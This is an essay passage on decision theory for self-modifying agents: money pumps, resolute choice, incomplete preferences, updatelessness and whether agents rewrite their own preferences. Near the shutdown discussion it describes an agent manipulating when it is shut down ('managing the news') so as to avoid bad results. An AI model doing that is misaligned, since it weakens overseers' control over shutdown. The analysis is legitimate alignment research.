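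Thornley and Gustafsson argued about this under the same forum post. Thornley had proposed a policy of this kind for agents with gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson objected that the policy gives an agent no reason to rule anything out at the later node. Thornley was willing to grant this. He claimed that advanced AI agents might behave this way whether or not rationality requires it, and he thought separability was much less plausible as a prediction about such agents than as a principle of rationality.

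Defenders of the other versions can give the same reply. If someone built a program that followed its plans against its preferences, proving it irrational wouldn't change what it did at the third offer. Gustafsson's objections are about which preferences and choices an agent can justify, so an argument about how self-modifying agents will behave needs further premises.

### What changes when an agent adopts a plan

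Revision changes the agent's preferences, which are part of its design, so an agent that is resolute in this way is already its own successor when it reaches the third offer. Constraint is a lock when the later choices are self-modifications, as they are in Three Offers. In Tuesday or Wednesday, constraint could be a change in the program's own choice rule or an arrangement with someone else to withhold the 16, which would leave the program's design unchanged.

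A Counter-Preferential agent may not have modified itself. Suppose its rule has always been "make a plan, then follow it". When it plans to keep A, it stores the plan and goes on using the same rule. Storing a plan is no more a self-modification than ordinary learning is. But a sophisticated agent that decides to start following its plans does modify itself, because it replaces its choice rule, even though its preferences stay the same.

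Similarly, an agent that has always cared about steadfastness doesn't change its design when it makes a plan, whether we describe the concern as second-order or include it in the outcomes. But if an agent acquires the concern to get through Three Offers, it modifies itself by adding a preference. The Conservative agent only stores a plan.

We can tell these cases apart by imagining that someone erases the agent's record of its plan just before the third offer.

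| Version | After the erasure | Has adopting the plan changed the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Becomes C | No, if it already followed its plans |
| Revision | Keeps A | Yes |
| Constraint | Keeps A | Yes, if the constraint is in the agent itself |
| Second-Order | Becomes C | No, if it already valued steadfastness |
| Fine-Grained | Becomes C | No, if it already cared about keeping plans |
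| Conservative | Becomes C, as it would have anyway | No |

Without the record, neither the Counter-Preferential agent nor the agents that value steadfastness have a plan to follow. The Revision agent still prefers A, although it has forgotten why. This also distinguishes Revision from the Fine-Grained version, which otherwise looks just like it at the third offer.

### Putting a price on the plan

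If adopting a plan changes the agent, then declining the lock and adopting the plan is a different option from merely declining the lock. Gustafsson therefore adds it to the tree as a separate branch, which can then include any downside of adopting the plan.

Suppose the lock costs $10, and the agent can instead rewrite itself, by revision or constraint, so that it will keep A. If the rewrite costs $12, the agent buys the lock. If the rewrite costs $4, the agent prefers it both to the lock and to declining everything and becoming B, so it ends up with A minus $4. Only a free rewrite lets it keep A without loss. Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible case in which the rewrite costs too much, because the agent then faces the original problem again.

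This is less damaging in practice to an agent that can always rewrite itself cheaply. In the extended version of the pump, an agent without that ability pays over $1,000,000 to keep A, while one that can always rewrite itself for $4 never has to pay more than that. An exploiter could still offer the lock for $3.99, but that is a weak reason to worry about having cyclic preferences.

A defender of resoluteness could go further and count free rewriting among the agent's abilities. Gustafsson's agents work out the whole tree in advance for free, so perhaps they should be able to adopt plans for free too. But foresight leaves the agent's preferences and options as they were. Revision removes the preferences that the argument was meant to test, and constraint removes the later choices through which those preferences led to a loss. An agent that escapes in either way has shown that it can avoid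 the loss by changing, which is compatible with everything Gustafsson says about its original preferences.

Being able to rewrite itself for free doesn't help the agent choose a plan, either. The agent avoids the fee, but its preferences among the plans it could bind itself to are as cyclic as its preferences among repairs.

The argument from price is weakest against an agent that has always followed its plans. Such an agent doesn't need to buy a rewrite, because it adopts a plan just by working through the decision tree and choosing an ending. Someone could perhaps charge it for the time this takes, but a sophisticated agent also needs time to make its predictions. Gustafsson therefore has to rely on his first objection, that refusing C while preferring it is irrational. Even if he is right, the agent still finishes Three Offers with design A, its money and its cyclic preferences.

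## Keeping to a plan when preferences are incomplete

Gustafsson's objection to refusing C doesn't apply to an agent that never has to refuse something it prefers. If an agent's preferences merely have gaps, its plan may only have to settle choices between options it doesn't rank.

Kay, for example, prefers a seven-day beach holiday to a six-day one, but has no preference between either holiday and a painting course. She has booked the seven-day holiday. If she can swap it for the course and then swap the course for the six-day holiday, she could lose a day at the beach without either swap going against her preferences.

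She can prevent this by planning to keep the course if she ever gives up the seven days for it. At the second swap, the plan requires her to keep B, which takes no willpower because she doesn't prefer A to B. The agent that waited on Tuesday, by contrast, had to turn down a payment it preferred. The same plan works if A+, A and B are designs. A program might have no preference between a version of itself that is better at algebra (A+) and one that is better at geometry (B), and still have none if the algebra version ran slightly slower (A).

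This series of offers is called a single-souring money pump because the last option is a slightly worse version of the first. In a single-sweetening pump, the last option is slightly better than the first.

| | The agent has | First offer | Second offer, if it accepts the first | The mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | A+ | B | A | Accepting both offers |
| Sweetening | A | B | A+ | Refusing the first offer |

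In the sweetening version, an agent that refuses B keeps A when it could have had A+. It can avoid this by planning to accept B and then choose either B or A+. Again, neither step goes against a preference.

Without a plan, an agent with incomplete preferences can keep losing money indefinitely. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe such an agent in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. It swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again ten cents poorer. They set this problem aside, but suggest in a note that the agent might escape by being resolute or by taking its past choices into account.

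### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposed a general policy for agents with incomplete preferences, later called the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option X must not later choose anything it likes less than X. The rule forbids Kay to take A once she has given up A+. It also ends the ten-cent cycle in the first round, because going back to A after paying for B+ would leave the agent with A minus ten cents, which is less than the A it started with.

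Thornley proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It foresaw this choice, so it would have taken X if it preferred X to both. Now suppose the rule forbids Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and so requires Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. It therefore prefers X to both options and would have taken X, which contradicts the supposition that it turned X down.

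The last step of this proof fails in Three Offers, where preferences are cyclic. An agent that followed the Caprice Rule there would keep A without paying, but only by acting against its preference for C over A. The rule would forbid it to become C at the third offer, because it would already have turned down B, which it prefers to C.

Thornley argued against the view that advanced AI agents will end up maximizing expected utility because any other agent will inevitably lose something it values. He pointed out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If an agent can safely keep its preferences incomplete, those arguments don't apply to it either.

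Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives a practical reason for wanting preference gaps to last. He proposes training AI agents to have no preference between possible lives of different lengths, so that they have no reason to give anything up to avoid being shut down. Such an agent might notice that gaps can lead to losses and fill them in advance. Thornley answers that it can keep to plans instead. As in his exchange with Gustafsson, he needs to claim only that an agent can do this, whether or not doing so is rational. That claim seems right for gaps, because keeping to a plan requires the agent to break ties in a certain way, which a programmer could write into its code.

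### Ranking whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a more precise rule that builds on Strong Maximality, which *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposed for single choices. Under Strong Maximality, an agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another. It then eliminates any remaining option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until there are no more options to eliminate. For example, suppose the agent prefers Z to Y, is indifferent between Y and X, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. It eliminates Y because it prefers Z, and then X because it considers X exactly as good as Y.

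The rule leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent. That is, they contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. An agent with incomplete preferences can meet this condition, but the agent in Three Offers can't.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. An agent may follow a plan from a node if

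- the plan survives Strong Maximality among the plans still open to the agent, and
- no other such plan was preferable to it earlier in the tree.

Once Kay has swapped A+ for B, both B and A satisfy the first condition. The second condition rules out A, because the plan that leads to A was worse than keeping A+ from the start.

Petersen calls an agent opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. This is more demanding than requiring that the agent can't be forced into a loss. A myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences meets that weaker requirement, but it can still move from A+ to B to A.

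| Model of choice | What the new rule achieves |
|---|---|
| Naive | The agent is opportunistic, and a plan that is acceptable now stays acceptable. With chance events, the proof requires that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. |
| Sophisticated | The same holds without that requirement. Backward induction with ordinary Strong Maximality isn't enough. |
| Resolute | The agent avoids these losses by definition, because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start. |

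Naive choice does so well here because the second condition depends on options the agent has already passed up. Petersen's naive and sophisticated agents therefore also violate separability, but only when choosing among options that their preferences permit. The proofs for chance events also assume that preferences stay the same, so they cover an agent that rewrites its memory or speed, but not D0 in Two-Step Rewrite, whose successor has different preferences.

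### A committee that gains by agreeing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell defended the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members have complete preferences and can each veto a change. For example, two people sharing a pizza might both prefer pepperoni (A+) to mushroom (A), while one likes anchovy (B) best and the other likes it least. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

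Both members can lose by using their vetoes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they start with mushroom and may swap it for anchovy, or start with anchovy and may swap it for pepperoni. One member or the other vetoes each swap, so they have a 1/2 chance of mushroom and a 1/2 chance of anchovy. If they had agreed before the toss to accept either swap, they would have had a 1/2 chance of anchovy and a 1/2 chance of pepperoni. Both would have been better off, because the chance of anchovy is the same and they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

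After making this agreement, they behave as if they ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them by committing to trades of this kind, sometimes with particular probabilities. This is the general argument for self-repair. It avoids a difficulty that arises with cycles, because an agent can fill a gap without reversing any preference it has, but must reverse one to break a cycle.

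An agent may not be able to complete its preferences fully. Bales and colleagues point out that complete preferences would require a finite agent to have preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, and that keeping them all consistent could take enormous computing power. The agent could still fill the gaps it expects to matter.

### Choice 0

Thornley replied under the post that the committee loses only because it considers each swap separately. In the sweetening pump, an agent with foresight sees that it can reach A+ through B, so it doesn't keep A.

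A commenter then added an earlier decision to the tree. At "choice 0", before the first offer, the agent can keep its present way of choosing or complete its preferences. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences accepts B half the time and, when it does, goes on to A+ half the time.

| At choice 0 | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gaps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
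| Always accept B, then choose as before | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always accept B, then take A+ three times in four | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The commenter first proposed the change in the middle row, but it replaces some of the chance of A with a chance of B, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A. The change in the last row only replaces A with A+. The agent should therefore be willing to pay a small fee for it, so the gaps in its preferences would cause a loss after all.

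The commenter later withdrew the claim that this defeats the Caprice Rule. The calculation applies to an agent that sometimes keeps A, but an agent that follows the rule with foresight always accepts B. Its chance of keeping A is therefore already zero before the change, and in the last row it would make the same choices as it does now. The commenter now thought such an agent had nothing to gain by modifying itself.

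Thornley's general answer was that an agent has no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it knows that a better prospect is available. If it knows, it already takes that prospect. If it doesn't know, it may do worse than it could have, but it doesn't foresee the loss. A designer who foresaw the loss could complete the agent's preferences, but might also prefer to leave them incomplete.

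### When chance decides the offers

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley extended his reply to cases where the agent knows the probabilities of future offers. Suppose an agent with A can accept B, and then has a 50% chance of being offered a swap of B for A+. If it would take A+ with probability p when offered, accepting B gives it a 0.5p chance of ending up with A+ and otherwise leaves it with B. The agent can compare this prospect with A and take whichever it prefers. If it prefers neither, neither choice goes against its preferences.

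Suppose the agent would always take A+, so that accepting B leads to A+ or B with equal chances. One of these outcomes is better than A and neither is worse, so it may seem that the agent should accept. Bales and colleagues suggest a principle that would require this. They call an option competitive if, however things turn out, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's. If some options are competitive and others aren't, the principle requires the agent to choose a competitive one.

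Thornley rejects requirements of this kind because they can lead to cycles. The following prospects show how.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y in state 1 and neither better nor worse in the other states, so an agent choosing between the two would have to take X. For the same reason, it would have to take Y over Z and Z over X. A principle meant to help the agent handle gaps in its preferences would therefore make its choices cyclic.

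The coin toss with the pizzas is harder for Thornley, because the coin is tossed before the agent has turned anything down. The Caprice Rule permits the agent to keep mushroom if the coin lands one way and anchovy if it lands the other. Before the toss, the agent can choose among four plans.

| Plan | Resulting prospect |
|---|---|
| Refuse either swap | 1/2 A, 1/2 B |
| Accept only B | B for certain |
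| Accept only A+ | 1/2 A, 1/2 A+ |
| Accept either swap | 1/2 B, 1/2 A+ |

Whether refusing both swaps is a mistake depends on how the agent should compare gambles. Refusing is competitive, because it leaves the agent with something no worse than the swap would have, however the coin lands. Bales and colleagues argue that competitive options are always permissible. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must look at the overall chances instead. By that standard, it must prefer accepting either swap to refusing both.

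If Bales and colleagues are right, the agent gains nothing here by filling the gaps in its preferences. It does gain if the opposing view is right, but it can get the same benefit by choosing a plan before the toss. Petersen's rule also leads it to choose a plan then, since the rule ranks whole plans and excludes refusing both. The agent must then keep to that plan. If it chose again after the toss, it could refuse B as part of one acceptable plan or A+ as part of another, and so be prepared to refuse both.

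Thornley's dilemma therefore still holds under this kind of uncertainty, but the Caprice Rule alone isn't enough to support it. An agent that can't plan across chance events would have a reason to give something up to complete its preferences.

The other half of the dilemma concerns offers the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose it refuses B, unaware that B would have led to A+. Petersen notes that an agent with complete preferences might also refuse B and later regret it, if it were indifferent between A and B. Completing the first agent's preferences would have helped only if it had then happened to rank B above A.

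The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which an agent knows that unexpected offers are common but can't list them. The agent can't rank plans for offers it can't describe, but it can foresee that a series of unconnected, arbitrary choices might go badly. In the coin-toss example, giving B any fixed position in its ranking would stop the agent from refusing both swaps. To avoid this kind of outcome, the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences or adopt a standing plan to choose as if it had.

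### Whether planning fills the gaps anyway

If an agent must choose as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences, it may not matter that the gaps remain. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. With each choice, the plan might rule out more options, until the agent behaves exactly as if its preferences were complete. Kay already does this to a small degree, because once she has swapped A+ for B, she reliably keeps B rather than taking A, as she would if she preferred B.

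In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen's answer for an agent that knows its decision tree is to distinguish the options it may choose from the one it does choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily and sets off. Anyone watching can now predict where it will end up, but both destinations were acceptable when it started. Likewise, Kay could have planned to end with A+ or B, and never with A. Her later choice only carries out that plan, so her options haven't narrowed since the start.

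This doesn't work for an agent that discovers new offers as it goes. Suppose Kay chose the course over seven days at the beach, expecting no further offers, and is then offered six days at the beach. To avoid ending up with less than she could have had, she must keep the course. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling but proves a limit on it for trees without chance events. The possible outcomes are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. However the tree grows, each class keeps at least one outcome that the rule never forces the agent to give up for an outcome in another class. The agent's options narrow to the best of each class, but it can still choose any of the classes.

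The proof requires outcomes to divide neatly into such classes, and Kay's probably don't. She can compare six days at the beach with sixty, and might well prefer sixty days to the course, but she can't compare six days with the course. The agents in Thornley's proposal fit the proof better, because no improvement, however large, would make them prefer a life of one length to a life of another.

Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks one of several plans. From then on, Wentworth argued, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen answered that attributing such preferences to the agent would lead to false predictions. An agent that chooses B from A, A+ and B today may choose A+ from the same three options tomorrow, which it wouldn't do if it preferred B to A+.

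Over repeated fresh choices, an agent with gaps in its preferences can be told apart from one with a fixed ranking. Within a single decision tree, however, its behavior always fits some complete ranking. For example, suppose an agent with such gaps chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both of its choices. It may end up with B+ and B. An agent that was indifferent between A and B+ could not, because it would prefer A, and therefore A+, to B. But an agent that ranked the four options B+, B, A+, A from best to worst would make the same choices.

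This matters for shutdown, where designers care about what the agent does in a single run. The commenter who proposed choice 0 later gave an example in which an agent makes an observation, which is lucky 90% of the time, and can then shut itself down or carry on. The agent prefers the lucky result of carrying on to the unlucky one, but has no preference between shutdown and either result.

| | Lucky result | Unlucky result | Shutdown |
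|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random after the observation | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Planning before the observation | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, the agent plans to shut down whenever it is unlucky, and 4/9 of the time when it is lucky. The overall chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the agent has replaced every unlucky result with a lucky one, without filling a gap in its preferences or acting against a preference. It now uses shutdown to avoid bad results, which is a problem for designers who wanted it not to influence the timing of shutdown. Thornley had already described this kind of behavior, which he calls managing the news, as a limitation of his proposal.

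## Whether resolute choice keeps an incoherent agent stable

The agent that planned before its observation got rid of every unlucky result without changing any of its preferences. If planning can generally do this, an agent with incoherent preferences doesn't need to repair them. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz considers resolute choice as an alternative to backward induction and grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. But an agent that nobody can exploit could still want to change itself.

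### Three kinds of stability

We can ask whether three different things about a resolute agent are stable:

- Its behavior is stable if it never ends up with less than it could have kept.
- Its preferences are stable if it has no wish to rewrite them.
- Its choice rule is stable if it has no wish to stop being resolute.

An agent can have one kind of stability without the others. A myopic agent with cyclic preferences has no reason to rewrite them because it foresees no loss, but it still loses money in the standard money pump. An agent that is resolute in the Revision sense avoids the loss, but only by changing its preferences. A sophisticated agent might be content with its preferences but want a different choice rule. In Three Offers, it would rather be able to keep to a plan than pay for the lock.

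In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Similarly, they say that an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it wouldn't modify that other self, given the chance. In the "Tuesday or Wednesday" example, the sophisticated agent on Monday doesn't trust its Tuesday self, since it would pay to change how that self discounts.

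They also warn that a property rarely tiles by itself, because any argument that it will last relies on other properties of the agent that must last too. If a resolute agent leaves its incoherent preferences alone because its plans keep them from doing harm, those preferences will stay stable only as long as its resolve does. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* likewise reports theorems that limit how an agent can combine ways of scoring gambles with ways of relating earlier choices to later ones.

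### Why planning could make rewriting pointless

Suppose a rewrite would change how an agent chooses but not what it is able to do. Without the rewrite, the agent could still plan to do anything it would do after the rewrite. A resolute agent would carry out that plan, so it has nothing to gain from the rewrite on Monday, and paying even a small fee for it would be a mistake. A naive agent reasons the same way, but it is wrong about what it will do on Tuesday.

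Demski and colleagues prove a version of this claim for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what it now knows. The usual illustration is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

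½·(−10) + ½·100 = 45

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that considers only what it can still affect refuses after heads, because the $10 is then a pure loss. An updateless agent pays. So does a resolute agent that made a plan before the toss, but the updateless agent would pay even if it had never made one.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, including a response to every observation it might make. For any policy π that includes self-modifications, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behavior without modifying the agent. If π has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it move the iron in the same way without changing the circuits, then act as the altered circuits would have made it act.

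The theorem also needs an assumption of fairness: the value of a policy depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it computes what to do. An environment that punishes agents for walking east is fair in this sense, since they can walk somewhere else, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ is not. Given fairness,

EU(π) = EU(eff(π)),

so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to all the others.

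This proof carries over to incoherent agents more easily than Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues does. The proof compares each policy only with its own twin, so it requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that have the same effects. Even an agent with cyclic preferences can meet this requirement.

The theorem applies only when the twin is available, though. The repair in Three Offers has a twin because the agent can decline every offer without first repairing its ranking. Becoming design C has no twin, since design A can't achieve C's accuracy by imitating it. The theorem therefore covers changes to an agent's preferences and choice rule, but not changes that give it new abilities. Like Theorem 16, it also allows the agent to rewrite itself when it is indifferent.

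### Remembering every choice, or choosing only once

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong describes two ways an idealized agent could escape the pressure to become coherent. One is to remember its past decisions. The agent follows whatever preferences it has, but checks its record before each choice and chooses something else if following them would violate transitivity or independence in a way that would hurt it.

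In the standard money pump, this agent swaps A for C and then C for B. When offered A⁻ for B, it refuses because its record of past holdings includes A, so it ends with B. In Three Offers, it follows its preferences throughout, turning down the lock and B and then accepting C, because none of these choices makes it pay for something it already had. It pays nothing in either case and has no need to edit its preferences.

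The record doesn't help with preferences that change. D0 becomes D1 because it prefers D1, and D1 becomes D2 because it prefers D2. Neither choice conflicts with an earlier one, so a check for cycles finds nothing wrong. Similarly, nothing the agent did on Monday conflicts with taking the 16 on Tuesday.

Armstrong's other remedy is an "ultra choice" made at the start. The agent considers every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs, works out the consequences of each, and chooses one. Because it chooses only once, it can't contradict itself across a series of choices. In the Tuesday or Wednesday example, Monday's agent would choose a rule that takes the 30. In the urn example, the agent would choose a rule that gambles after a white ball.

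An ultra choice closely resembles resolute choice, but Armstrong notes that choosing among such rules is equivalent to choosing among decision algorithms. An agent that makes an ultra choice and then runs the chosen algorithm may never consult its old preferences again. A Counter-Preferential resolute agent still has those preferences at every node and acts against them when its plan requires it.

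### A cycle leaves no best plan

The ultra choice and the theorem both assume that the agent can find a best policy. In Three Offers there isn't one, because the agent's preferences among policies are cyclic, like its preferences among designs. Combining many choices into one deals with violations of independence and with shifting preferences, but it doesn't remove cycles, which persist even when all the options are available at once.

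A defender can reply that the agent needs only an acceptable plan that it will carry out, not a best plan. The Uncovered-Choice Rule leaves it three acceptable plans, and the agent avoids the fee whichever one it adopts.

Resolute choice keeps the agent's behavior stable as long as the agent doesn't reconsider its plan. Suppose it has planned to keep A but reconsiders before the first offer arrives. It switches to the plan to become C, then to the plan to become B, and then back to the plan to keep A, because it prefers each new plan to the last. If each switch uses a cent's worth of computing time, the agent loses three cents per cycle, so it is caught in a money pump before anyone has made it an offer. To avoid this, it must be resolute in choosing a plan as well as in carrying it out.

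The agent also needs some way to pick the plan. For endless series of offers, Gustafsson suggests that an agent should discard any rationale that it would no longer find compelling at the nodes it would lead to. If each offer adds a little money, for example, a plan to stop after the seventeenth fails this test, because nothing is special about seventeen and the agent would see no reason to stop when it got there.

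By that standard, all three plans in Three Offers are questionable, since each requires the agent to refuse something it prefers. A programmer could add a tie-breaking rule, such as "of the acceptable plans, adopt the one with the fewest self-modifications". This would select the plan to keep A, but then the rule, rather than the agent's resolve, would explain why that design survived.

### Whether D1 keeps D0's plan

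In Two-Step Rewrite, D0's best plan is to become D1 and stop there. But D1 has to do the stopping, so D0's resolve helps at that point only if D1 inherits both the plan and the disposition to keep to it.

| What D1 inherits | What D1 does | Value to D0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Becomes D2 | 2 |
| The plan, without the resolve | Becomes D2, knowing that D0 planned otherwise | 2 |
| The resolve, without the plan | Makes its own plan to become D2, and keeps to it | 2 |
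| Both | Remains D1 | 6 |

A resolute D0 therefore has to make the same kind of prediction as a sophisticated one. If it adopts its favorite plan without checking what D1 will be like, it can end up with 2, just as the naive D0 did. If it isn't sure that both will survive the rewrite, it needs the chance that they will to be above 3/4, as it did when D1 was indifferent.

The problem specifies that D1 prefers to become D2, but not D1's choice rule. D1 could have that preference and still follow its predecessor's plans. If D1 lacks this disposition, D0 can't add it, because the problem rules out any successor that works like D1 but won't modify itself again.

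D1 may have some reason to cooperate if it would rather be in charge itself than have D0 in charge. D0 would never have installed D1 if it had expected D1 to become D2, so D1 is better off with the plan than it would have been without one. D1 then passes Gauthier's test for keeping to a resolution, like the farmer whose neighbor has already helped with his harvest. But Gustafsson's reply to Gauthier applies here too. Once D1 is in charge, D0 is no longer an alternative, and D1 prefers D2 to itself.

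Making D1 updateless would not solve the problem. Demski and colleagues describe agents whose information changes but whose utility function stays the same. An updateless D1 would choose the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it knows now, but it would still judge policies by its own utilities, and so become D2. D1 would have to use D0's utilities to stop where D0 wanted. A rule requiring each successor to do this would work, but D1's own preferences would then have no influence on the decision.

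### Deleting resolve at the last offer

Three Offers raises a different problem because the agent that made the plan also makes the final choice. Suppose that at the third offer, where it planned to refuse C, the agent can also edit its choice rule. It could remove its commitment to the plan and then accept C.

Whether resolute choice keeps an incoherent agent stable depends on what the agent's resolve covers. If the resolve applies only to offers from outside, nothing stops the agent from deleting it. This kind of resolve doesn't help an agent with foresight, which can predict that it would delete its resolve whenever the plan kept it from something it preferred. It therefore pays for the lock, exactly as a sophisticated agent does.

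The result is different if the agent's resolve covers all its actions, including self-modification. The agent then follows its plan when it has the chance to delete its resolve, just as it does at every other node. If the plan is to keep A, deleting the resolve to become C departs from the plan as much as accepting C would. An agent that would refuse C would also refuse the deletion, so it needs no lock.

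Anyone who already thinks it irrational to refuse C will think this refusal just as bad, because the agent again turns down something that leads to an outcome it prefers. Deletion adds a practical danger, however, because the part of a program that makes edits may not check the plans stored in another part. For instance, a maintenance routine might adjust the choice rule whenever the program reports that it would prefer a different result. Such a program would need a lock that protects its resolve from edits. This could be more useful than a lock on design A, since it would also protect later plans and still permit rewrites that the agent had planned. But it would also bind the agent to plans that turned out badly.

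In the discussion under Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai raises the general question of whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. Dai calls this self-endorsement and thinks sophisticated choice lacks it. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, a sophisticated agent would turn itself into one that pays the $10.

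In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits an agent who uses it to choose a decision theory to choose that same theory. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test and argues that this counts against them. The philosopher Sylvester Kollin, who brought this work into the discussion, thought sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but that the answers for both models could depend on how one interprets them.

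Whether resolute choice recommends itself also depends on when the agent asks and what it compares. Before the first of the Three Offers, the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits a resolute rule that leads to A. At the third offer, the agent should drop that rule if it judges by what it can still reach, but may keep it if it judges by the whole tree. Judging by the whole tree means giving up separability, so resolute choice recommends itself at the third offer only to an agent that has already given it up.

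Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if it always leads to the same acts as its resolute version. Kollin found this definition close to begging the question, and it makes the test useless here because resolute choice passes automatically, whether or not an agent at the third offer would want to keep it.

### Plans made with too little knowledge

So far the agent has known which offers are coming and remembered everything it needs. Gustafsson's agent can remember turning down B, but he assumes separability, so he denies that the memory gives it a reason to refuse C. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, overlooks this when it objects that his case against cyclic preferences works only if agents have no memory, since an agent could look at the full tree and avoid the loss. Memory does matter to a defender of resolute choice, who thinks that remembering the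 earlier choice can give the agent a reason to refuse C.

Real agents have limited memory and computing power, and plans require a lot of both. Suppose an agent will see one of 20 signals and can respond to each in two ways. It has 40 options to evaluate if it treats each signal separately, but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, if it ranks whole plans.

Jaffray proposes a method that spares the agent from comparing every possible plan. The agent assigns positive weights to the possible events, as if they were probabilities, and finds the plan with the highest expected gain by ordinary backward induction. Every plan it finds this way is undominated. It repeats this with several sets of weights, and then its successive selves, working back from the last, choose among the resulting plans by their real preferences. The agent may miss the plan it would have liked best.

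Demski and colleagues have a related worry about their own theorem. An agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation doesn't need to trust a later self. But realistic agents must do some of their thinking when a decision comes up, so their earlier selves can't know exactly what they will choose.

An updateless agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above 2/3, though it would do better to press green twice. An agent in this position has a reason to turn itself into one that plans all its responses at once.

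Demski and colleagues prove that their one-at-a-time agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself if, among other conditions, it has no coordination problem of this kind. Each self-modification must change only one response and must not trigger others. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

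An agent that can calculate everything may still overlook some possibilities. Soto's post is about the tension between committing to a policy and learning. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or yield. Aggression succeeds against a player who yields, but if both are aggressive, both get the worst result. A commenter pointed out that a player who expects the other to yield when aggression is guaranteed has a reason to modify itself into a program that is always aggressive. If both players reason this way, they both get the worst result.

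The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it never has a reason to stay ignorant. Soto agreed but argued that the hard part remains unsolved. An agent can make better choices by responding to what it learns, but this can also let others exploit it. It has to decide in advance how its later choices may depend on what it learns, using the beliefs it has at that point, and agents with different beliefs may decide differently.

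A variant of counterfactual mugging shows that this decision can change whether the agent should pay. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses. Suppose that after seeing them, the agent assigns a 95% chance to heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.05·100 − 0.95·10 = −4.5 dollars, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor bases the reward on what the agent would do across all the sequences of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay.

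Demski and colleagues point out that the initial beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost arbitrary, because it hasn't yet had time to think. If it commits itself permanently at that stage, its behavior may be stable but bad. Another commenter under Soto's post suggested that agents should update on the results of their own thinking but not on what they observe. Soto replied that other agents might take advantage of this, and the commenter accepted that it would sometimes leave the agent worse off.

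In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose something between keeping a plan at all costs and starting again. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had missed, it revises its original beliefs to include that possibility and reconsiders its plan from there. According to a reply under the piece, the agent asks what it should have believed at the start, had it been aware of what it is aware of now, rather than what its less aware self would have wanted.

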